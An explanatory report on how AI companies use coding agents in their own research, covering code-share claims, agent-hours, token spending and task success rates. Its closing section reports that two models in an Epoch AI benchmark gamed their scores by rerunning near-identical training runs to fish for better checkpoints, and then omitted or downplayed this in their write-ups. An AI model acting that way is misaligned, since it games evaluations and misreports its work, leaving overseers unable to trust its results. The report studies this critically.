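# How AI companies rely on coding agents to build their own AI, and what it means for automated AI research

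## What coding agents do inside an AI company

A coding agent is an AI model that reads, writes and runs code on its own, over many steps, to complete a task a person has set. Software firms of every kind use these agents, and leading AI companies also use them to work on the programs that train new models, the tests that measure what those models can do, and the systems that serve them to customers. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code entering its shared codebase in May 2026. Researchers at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, use agents throughout the working day, often several at once.

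Coding agents can help build the models that succeed them. If they help a lot, each generation of models could arrive more quickly than the last. The agents' mistakes can also end up in the next model, or in the tests meant to catch its faults. How much either possibility matters depends on what work the agents do, which is more varied than "writing code" suggests.

### From a request to merged code

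An agent is a large language model, the kind of system that powers a chatbot, combined with ordinary software. *When Agents Train Algorithms*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes this software as code that prompts the model to follow a procedure, often with tools such as a console for running programs. The model only produces text. When that text is a command, such as one to open a file or run tests, the software carries it out and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces its next command. This cycle repeats until the model outputs a message that it has finished or needs the user's help.

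Anthropic has described one such job. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, the programs that train models on large clusters of computers. An engineer asked Claude to solve the problem while jobs were still crashing, giving it little more than some text and access to the cluster, and Claude worked out the method itself. It went through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, until it isolated the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic considers two to three days normal for such work. Anthropic chose the example, however, and open-ended jobs like this one still fail a fair share of the time.

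A working fix becomes part of what the company runs only after someone merges it into the shared codebase. It usually gets there as a pull request, which is a set of edits to the existing code submitted for approval. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs, security flaws and other defects before it can be merged. Engineers direct the work and review the result. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote in January 2026 that he had shipped 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that, with Claude writing every line (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). A person who spent ten hours only reading those 27 changes would have about 22 minutes for each.

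Review matters partly because code can work and still be unfit to merge. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, ran early-2025 agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but couldn't easily be used as it was, because its test coverage, formatting or general quality was poor. Those agents are now old, and by May 2026 many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, thought Claude's code was roughly as good as the human-written code around it.

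### The six phases of AI R&D

Writing and merging code is one part of AI R&D, the research and engineering by which companies design, train, test and serve AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to list the other parts in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It modelled the list on O\*NET, a catalogue of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks that economists use to study automation. O\*NET's closest entry, for computer and information research scientists, is too vague to help much. One of its tasks, analysing problems and developing solutions "involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list of over sixty more specific tasks, sorted into six phases.

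| Phase | What it covers | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing which experiment to run next |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Devising a change to the training method that might improve a model |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the code for an experiment |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Watching a training run, catching a problem and getting the run healthy again |
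| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployments, outside research | Finding out why a model scored poorly on a benchmark |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing a memo on the main results |

Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement). At 3, the AI does large chunks of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and the person supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI called these ratings quite subjective. It also noted that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like how people do research now, which a list of human tasks would miss.

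In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI later used the six phases to sort its own agents' output. In January 2026, most of that output was research and infrastructure code, which belongs to the build phase. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

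High-level planning remained a very small share of what the agents wrote. That fits OpenAI's statement that people still set the research priorities, but the measure is too crude to show how much agents influence them. OpenAI counted tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and stating a decision takes far fewer tokens than writing a program. An agent could influence a research plan with one paragraph of advice, which would add little to the count.

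Companies often group the six phases into two kinds of work, engineering and research. Anthropic uses "engineering" for writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training, and "research" for deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing which ideas to try next. Job titles don't match this division. OpenAI, for example, calls everyone in its research organisation a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so figures for its "researchers" include a good deal of engineering.

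Both engineering and research tasks also range from narrow to open-ended. A new employee at Anthropic might be asked to fix a broken export button. A more experienced one might be given a goal but no method, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what a team should build next quarter. Anthropic reports that Claude can work out the method for a loosely specified engineering problem, and that it matches or beats skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. It remains much weaker at choosing goals, in both engineering and research. AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) had expected roughly this order. They thought engineering tasks would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and predicted that automation would arrive through coding.

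### From pasted snippets to agents that direct agents

Until 2023, Anthropic's engineers wrote code much like engineers at any other technology company. Then they began asking chatbots for short pieces of code, which they copied into their text editors. The chatbot could not edit files or run code itself, so if the code failed, an engineer had to paste the error message back into the chat and try again.

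Claude Code, which Anthropic launched as a research preview in February 2025, could edit files and run programs directly, see what went wrong and try again. Before the launch, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code. By 2026, agents could also hand hours of work to other agents. A growing number of OpenAI's researchers now have four or more agents running at once, counting both the agents they start and the "subagents" those agents start.

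Long unattended runs were still rare in ordinary use at the start of 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which summarises an Anthropic study, reports that the median stretch Claude Code worked without a person stepping in was about 45 seconds and had stayed fairly stable. The longest one in a thousand stretches, however, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. AI has worked alone for much longer in tests with generous budgets. In one of the largest tasks of a programming benchmark that Epoch AI described in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), an AI worked for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600.

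### The forecast of 90 percent

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known prediction about this shift weeks after Claude Code appeared. On 10 March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months we "may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He did not specify whose code he meant. Retellings tend to omit his qualification that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions, fit the new code to other people's, and judge whether a design was secure.

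The six months ended in September. The Information asked Claude to assess the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but it covered the whole industry. In October Amodei defended the forecast for a narrower group, telling Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported the remark in an article titled *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. When Benioff repeated the claim, Amodei qualified it, saying it held for "many teams" but "not uniformly".

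Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concluded that month in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the forecast had failed even for Anthropic. He drew on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic employees. He found that some teams did merge code that was about 90% AI-written, but they were a minority, and the company-wide share was more like 50%. Counting all code that was at all useful, including scripts that are run once and thrown away, would bring the share closer to 90%, but Greenblatt thought few listeners would have understood Amodei to mean that. He also doubted that the share was a good measure of productivity. AI makes low-value code very easy to produce, so its share of the total can rise steeply while engineers' useful output rises only a little. He guessed that even if AI did write 90% of the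 code, engineers would be less than twice as productive.

Greenblatt expected the forecast to come true for Anthropic 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026. Later figures are roughly consistent with this. In January 2026 Cherny put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%", while an Anthropic spokesperson gave Nolan a range of 70% to 90%. The figure of more than 80% for May 2026 is cautious, because the remainder also includes machine-generated code that no person typed. Within Anthropic, Amodei was right about the direction but at least several months too early. For programmers in general, he was wrong about the date. A January 2026 study in *Science*, which Nolan also cites, estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions from the United States on the code-hosting site GitHub.

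### Interns, researchers and successors

Amodei was talking about code, but the companies' present goals concern research as a whole. A step beyond those goals is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. Accounts differ on how much people would still be involved. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and writes that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, uses a looser definition, in which models build the next generation with "little human intervention". A company could meet the looser definition much earlier, so the significance of any announced progress towards recursive self-improvement depends on which definition the company is using.

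OpenAI has set itself two milestones on the way. The earlier one was an "automated research intern", a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced the goal in autumn 2025 with a deadline of September 2026, and when that month came it declared the goal met according to its own measurements. "Under human direction" is an important qualification. In the six months before the declaration, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention, in which someone corrected, redirected or took over from the agent.

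The next milestone is an "automated AI researcher", which OpenAI aims to have by March 2028. It would work under human supervision to advance both deep learning, the technique behind current models, and alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. Kahn says the researcher could take more initiative than the intern, setting its own questions and running experiments with less human input. Agents would then be working in the decide phase, where they now produce least.

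OpenAI argues that such a system could speed up safety research as well as other work. Many AI safety experts fear that capabilities would advance faster than the means of controlling them, and OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI progress to be "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", that is, limited by how well people can tell what their systems are doing.

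It is still unclear whether the companies' reliance on coding agents speeds up AI research or mostly produces more code, and whether people can still check the work. Speed and careful checking are in conflict. As agents at Anthropic produce more code, human review has become a new bottleneck, and the quickest way for a company to remove it would be to review less carefully.

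## How the companies count the work agents do

Anthropic counts the lines of code its agents write. OpenAI adds up the hours its agents run and calculates the price of the tokens they use. Google has reported the share of its code changes in which a person was still involved. A company can get a very high or very low figure for the same week's work depending on the unit it uses, so the published numbers are hard to compare and even harder to interpret as a measure of research.

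### One day's work, measured four ways

Suppose a programmer spends an eight-hour day working with one agent. The programmer asks the agent for a new feature, corrects it once and merges the result as a single 720-line change. The agent's work takes an hour. The programmer also fixes nine small bugs by hand, each with a 20-line change. In total, the shared codebase gains 900 lines in ten changes.

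| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's share of lines | 720 of 900 | 80% |
| Agent's share of changes | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Changes that no person steered or contributed to | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 1 hour to 8 hours | 0.125 |

Every row is correct. The share of lines weights each change by its length, so one long change can outweigh nine short ones. The share of changes counts a new feature the same as a corrected typo. If the agent had fixed the bugs and the programmer had written the feature, the agent would have 20% of the lines and 90% of the changes.

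None of these measures reflects how difficult or valuable the work was. If one of the nine bugs had been corrupting the results of every experiment the company ran, those 20 lines could easily be more valuable than the other 880.

### Anthropic's merged lines

For May 2026, Anthropic attributes to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code that its staff merged into production, meaning the code the company runs. Its leaders have publicly given a higher estimate, 90% or more, because they include scripts and experimental code.

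The wider count may be more relevant to AI research, because researchers write a lot of code that tests one idea, plots one result and never runs again, and little of it reaches production. But the wider count is the leaders' estimate, while the lower count was measured.

That measurement understates Claude's share for two reasons. The lines not credited to Claude include machine-generated code, and Anthropic acknowledges gaps in its attribution system that leave some of Claude's lines uncredited. Anthropic also gives no rule for crediting lines when Claude drafts a function and an engineer rewrites half of it.

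The company's other headline figure concerns volume. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (Anthropic's article opens by comparing 2026 with the whole of 2021–2025. Since output was already rising in 2025, 2024 makes the cleaner baseline.)

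Together, the two figures suggest that Claude's true share of production code is well above 80%, and that much of the code not credited to Claude wasn't typed by people either. If the typical engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all written by people, an eightfold rise would make that 800. If Claude wrote 80% of those, 160 would remain, and engineers who now mostly direct and review would be typing 60% more code than when they typed almost everything. If Claude wrote 90%, only 80 would remain. The arithmetic is rough, because "more than 80%" describes the whole company and the eightfold rise describes a typical engineer.

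Anthropic warns that lines of code reflect quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. It says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one motive for padding the count. But wordy agents can still inflate it. If an agent writes 200 lines where a careful engineer would have needed 50, all 200 go into the total.

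Code volume has grown sharply outside Anthropic too. Programmers made roughly one billion commits (saved sets of edits) on GitHub in 2025. By mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. That is about fourteen times as many commits, but few people would conclude that programmers had become fourteen times as productive.

Writing more code also doesn't produce proportionally more finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared firms that adopted AI coding tools earlier with firms that adopted them later, using 300 million work events, such as code edits and calendar entries, from 718 firms. Agents made people more productive at coding, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. The study covered many kinds of firms, and an AI company with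 better tools and automated reviewers might turn more of its added code into finished software. Even so, the amount of code merged is a closer measure of finished software than the amount agents write.

Counting lines of code sometimes understates what agents have done, because useful fixes can be short. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the interface through which customers' programs use its models. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

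### Using Claude and handing work to Claude

Before it published its figures for merged lines, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from a recalled 28% a year earlier. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work.

These answers are consistent because using an agent doesn't always mean handing work over to it. The most common daily use was debugging (55% of respondents), followed by asking Claude to explain existing code (42%). Someone who asks Claude to explain a file and then edits it by hand has used Claude for that task without delegating it. Respondents also understood "fully delegate" differently, with some taking it to mean work that needed no checking and others allowing for light oversight.

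The staff estimated that Claude had made them 50% more productive, compared with 20% a year before. Anthropic thought this roughly matched the 67% rise it recorded in merged pull requests per engineer per day when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. The match supports the estimate less than it seems to, because a pull request can be any size, and the staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work was on tasks nobody would otherwise have done, such as interactive dashboards and extra documentation. Some of this work was surely useful, but people usually skip tasks because they think others matter more, so doing the skipped tasks raises the count by more than it raises the value of the work.

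The sample probably leaned towards enthusiasts. Of the 132 responses, 68 came from open posts in internal channels and 64 from direct messages to 207 people. The replies weren't anonymous, and employees were telling their employer how well its product worked. The comparison with the previous year also relied on employees' memories.

Usage logs avoid some of these problems. Anthropic analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. Between those months, Claude's longest run of actions without human input in each transcript rose from an average of 9.8 actions to 21.2, and the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The share of transcripts in which people used Claude to build new features rose from 14% to 37%. Because Anthropic drew a sample from each period, that last rise shows that the mix of work changed, but not whether the company built more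 features.

The models in the survey, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, are now several generations old, and staff today could probably delegate much more. The survey is still a reason to read the later figures with caution, because AI can write a high share of the lines of code while people supervise nearly all of the work.

### Google's 88 percent

Google has published figures of both kinds. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated and engineers approved 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). The figure covers all of Google, most of which does not build AI models.

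Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which covers a Google DeepMind model, found that some components of AI R&D "are getting automated, but humans remain involved". According to Decrypt's article on the report, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

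Both halves of that statement can be true. In the imaginary day above, the agent wrote 80% of the lines and a person was involved in every change. The 88% also gives a rough figure for the changes agents make by themselves, about 12%. It probably excludes changes that a person only approved, since engineers at Google approve AI-generated code anyway and counting approvals would bring the figure close to 100%.

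"Steer or contribute" is a broad category. It covers both a change that a person half wrote and one where a person typed a single sentence of correction. Google's engineers could do far less work on each change next year and the figure would still be 88%, as long as they did something. The 12% is also hard to interpret without knowing which changes it includes, because a thousand routine updates to version numbers would count for more than a hundred new training methods.

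The code-quality company Sonar used another definition in its survey of the wider industry. It asked 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers, and they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Pichai's 75% covers only code that AI generated, so the gap between Google and the rest of the industry may be wider than the difference between 75% and 42%. But Pichai was speaking in April 2026 and these shares were rising quickly, so the later date could explain part of the gap.

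### Agent-hours at OpenAI

OpenAI's best-known figure measures how long agents run, not how much code they write. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an agent running) for every workday of human labour. Until June, the agents together had run for fewer hours than people worked, so the ratio at least tripled over the summer.

The calculation adds up every agent's running time, even when agents run at the same time, so one person can be responsible for more than 24 agent-hours in a day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day and notes that this total includes parallel runs and subagents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of its daily users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day, which takes at least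 three agents running at once.

An average of this kind can hide very uneven use. If ten researchers each work eight hours and one of them keeps twenty agents busy all day, that researcher accounts for 160 agent-hours. The other nine need to average only about ten agent-hours each for the group to reach OpenAI's ratio of 3.1. OpenAI's spending figures suggest that use is uneven, because in August a researcher at the 90th percentile used roughly twelve times as much as the median researcher.

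An hour of an agent's time has no fixed value in human hours, so 3.1 also shouldn't be read as three extra researchers for each human one. An agent might do in ten minutes what takes a person two days, or run all night and produce nothing usable. Runtime includes all the time agents spend on failed work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that even in October, agents finished only 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. Better agents could even lower the ratio. If a new model did every job in half the time and researchers gave it no extra work, the ratio would fall from 3.1 to 1.55.

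### Spending at list prices

OpenAI also converts its researchers' agent use into dollars. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. OpenAI reported in November that the median had reached $2,400 by October. Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day.

OpenAI calculates these sums by valuing the tokens at API prices, the rates it charges outside customers. Nobody actually pays the sums, and they can differ a good deal from what it costs the company to run its own models. The dollar figure is best understood as a weighted count of tokens, in which tokens from more expensive models count for more. That is an improvement on a plain count, but the total can rise because researchers switch to a pricier model, even if they hand over no more work.

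The growth is still striking. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fitted trend lines that allow the growth rate to change partway through and found that use has recently doubled about once a month. The two medians fit that pace, since a rise from $600 to $2,400 is two doublings in about two months. This pace can't last long, because another year of it from October would bring the median researcher's use to nearly $10 million a day.

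Token counts have risen even faster than the amount of code. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed logs from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and from ChatGPT. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the median employee in a legal role, the rise was 13-fold. Much of this growth reflects a switch from chatbots to agents. An agent repeatedly runs commands and processes the results, which can use many times more tokens than a chatbot's single answer to the same request.

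OpenAI says its usage figures cover most but not all of what its researchers do with agents, because their tools change so quickly. The true totals are therefore somewhat higher. The growth rates are less certain, because when OpenAI starts counting a tool, work that researchers were already doing with it looks like new work.

### Inputs and outputs

Runtime, tokens and dollars all measure what a company puts into its research. A laboratory that doubles its number of chemists won't necessarily discover more, because that also depends on what the chemists do and whether they have enough instruments. Similarly, agents need computing power to run experiments and people to check the results, and an extra hour of agent work adds little when either is short.

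The spending figures are some evidence that agents are useful, because computing power is scarce and the chips that run a researcher's agents could instead serve paying customers or train models. If OpenAI lets its researchers use four times as much computing power as it did two months earlier, its managers presumably think the work is worth it. This evidence is weaker than it would be in an ordinary market, because the researchers who decide how many agents to start don't pay for them, and because a company racing its competitors may spend heavily on something before it knows how well it works.

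OpenAI partly recognises this difference in its own classification. Its November report lists agent usage under "inputs", and lines of code changed per contributor, research experiments and a capabilities index under "outputs". Code is closer to a result than runtime is. But AI companies write training code to get better models, and by that standard merged lines of code and the number of experiments are inputs too.

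In a July 2026 research note, METR (2026) more strictly separates evidence about what AI contributes to the inputs of AI R&D from evidence about the output of that R&D, measured by how fast the models' capabilities improve. On the input side, METR finds it difficult to tell how large AI's contributions are relative to human effort, and warns that published reports favour successes. On the output side, working out how much of an improvement came from AI requires estimating how much came from human researchers and from greater computing power. Evidence about output also arrives late, because a gain in capability becomes visible only once a finished model has it.

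## Which research tasks agents finish, and where they fail

The share of tasks that agents finish is a better guide to their value than how long they run or how much code they write, but someone has to decide what counts as finished. OpenAI and Anthropic use AI models to judge this for their researchers' everyday work. Independent researchers more often give agents a predefined task and compare the result with what people achieved.

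### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI groups the tasks its researchers delegate to agents by how long each would take a person, and estimates what share the agents complete without intervention. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

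Whether agents succeed depends more on the type of work than on its length. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. A plausible reason is that monitoring mostly requires recognising signs of trouble, while serving code has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system.

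For its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records into categories, to decide whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Excluding these tasks could inflate the success rate. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 end ambiguously. The reported rate would be 50%, but if researchers had given up on the ambiguous tasks, the true rate would be 40%. OpenAI changed its method before calculating the November figures, so the rates in the two reports aren't comparable.

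A larger problem is that researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose agents finish half of the easier tasks in the two-to-four-hour band and a tenth of the harder ones. If a third of the delegated tasks are easy, agents finish about 23% overall. If researchers learn what agents are good at and start delegating 90% easy tasks, agents finish 46% without having improved. OpenAI cautions that the mix of tasks may have changed. Tests with fixed tasks leave little doubt that agents got better during 2026, but the logs aren't enough to determine how much of the doubling came from that improvement. Changes in delegation could also hide some of the improvement, because researchers who trust a better agent may give it harder work.

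### Open-ended sessions at Anthropic

Anthropic sorts its staff's Claude Code sessions by how well defined the task is, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Anthropic reports that sessions on open-ended problems succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

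Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 46% don't show whose agents are better, because how open-ended a task is and how long it takes a person are different measures of difficulty. An open-ended problem might take a person twenty minutes, and a six-hour task might come with exact instructions.

Anthropic also reports that its staff have intervened in Claude's work less and less often for a year, including on the most complex tasks. The judge counts a session as successful only if it needed no corrections, so this trend doesn't independently confirm the success rate. If staff checked Claude's work less carefully, they would make fewer corrections, and the success rate would probably rise.

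Success rates also leave out work that people never hand over to agents. A broader Anthropic index, described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), estimates the share of all the company's AI R&D that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The index weights tasks by the time people would spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Even so, it suggests that a company can have a high success rate on delegated tasks while people still lead, or closely direct, most of the research.

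### Work towards a fixed target

Agents are strongest when someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the result. Anthropic runs one such test whenever it releases a model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model, and Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

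The speedup depends on how wasteful the starting code is, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. If a program takes 100 minutes and 98 of them are waste, removing the waste makes it 50 times faster. If engineers have already tuned the program until only 10 of the 100 minutes are waste, removing the waste makes it only 11% faster. Anthropic therefore advises readers to compare models with each other and with a person on the same code. The human figure covers less than a day's work, so it doesn't measure the best an expert could eventually do.

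Public tests show similarly fast progress. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had near-perfect scores fifteen months later. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a human. That length rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR then began to run out of hard enough tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

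Agents have also carried out large pieces of real model development. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from what The Decoder calls a fairly underspecified prompt. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text, when developers shape its skills and behaviour. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. However, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on the model doesn't mention it.

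Agents can do well against a fixed target without new ideas. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents repeatedly improve a training program without internet access. It found that the models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and every component of the winning entries resembled a published technique.

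### Choosing the next step

Research taste is judgement about which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing or trusting. Anthropic tested one small part of it using real sessions from January to March 2026, in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took a detour that set the work back. It showed several Claude models only what had happened before the detour and asked each for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's.

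The judge preferred the choice of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, in 51% of the 129 moments. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

These percentages don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. An average club chess player who was shown a grandmaster's worst blunders would often suggest better moves, but would still lose a game to the grandmaster.

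Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This is some evidence that the judge wasn't simply favouring other Claudes, but the second set is biased the other way, against the models, because a strong move is hard to improve on.

A model's overall win rate would depend on how often researchers go astray. If one decision in ten is a detour and the other nine are strong, a model that wins 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong moments would win about 24% overall. It would win half of all decisions only if researchers went astray in roughly two thirds of them. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same moments, but its exact size is uncertain because there were only 129 moments.

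### Running a series of experiments

A research project is a long chain of such decisions, and agents have completed some projects very well. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude-powered agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. This matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel.

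Anthropic measured how much of the gap each method recovered between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If the weak supervisor scored 60 points and the strong model scored 80, a method that recovered half of the gap would score 70. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents recovered 97%.

The agents worked a total of 800 hours, while two people working normal hours would put in about 80 in a week. But the agents' computing cost only about $18,000, so a company could easily afford to repeat the exercise on other problems.

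More seriously, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which makes the 97% much less useful to a company that wants better models. An agent that tries many ideas against one score will keep some because they suit that setup, which may partly explain why the method worked less well elsewhere. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the choice of experiments from the coding. In each of eight new research tasks, the model under test designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent wrote the code and reported the results. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. The study compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. It recruited 24 experts for this, with at least two per task.

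One study measured experimental taste by how much computing power a researcher needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost per run. The study used few tasks, so the margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

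Final scores on the same tasks grew much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no recent change in the trend. The two results are compatible because research often has diminishing returns. Suppose an expert's score rises from 50 to 52 during the second half of a 40-hour budget. A model that reaches 52 after 17 hours is 2.3 times as efficient, even if its final score is only 53. A lab short of computing power would value that efficiency, but the model might not discover anything the expert had missed.

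TasteVal also doesn't test how models choose problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste. The models got a fixed problem and had to find a good approach to it.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which Epoch AI set agents a harder goal. The agents had to invent a new post-training technique as good as one human researchers had recently published. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to improve on.

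Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seemed to come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They reran nearly identical training runs so that chance would occasionally give a useless method a better score. The records show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved partway through training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Anyone who used such agents for real research would have to check all their findings, which would use up some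 of the time the agents saved.

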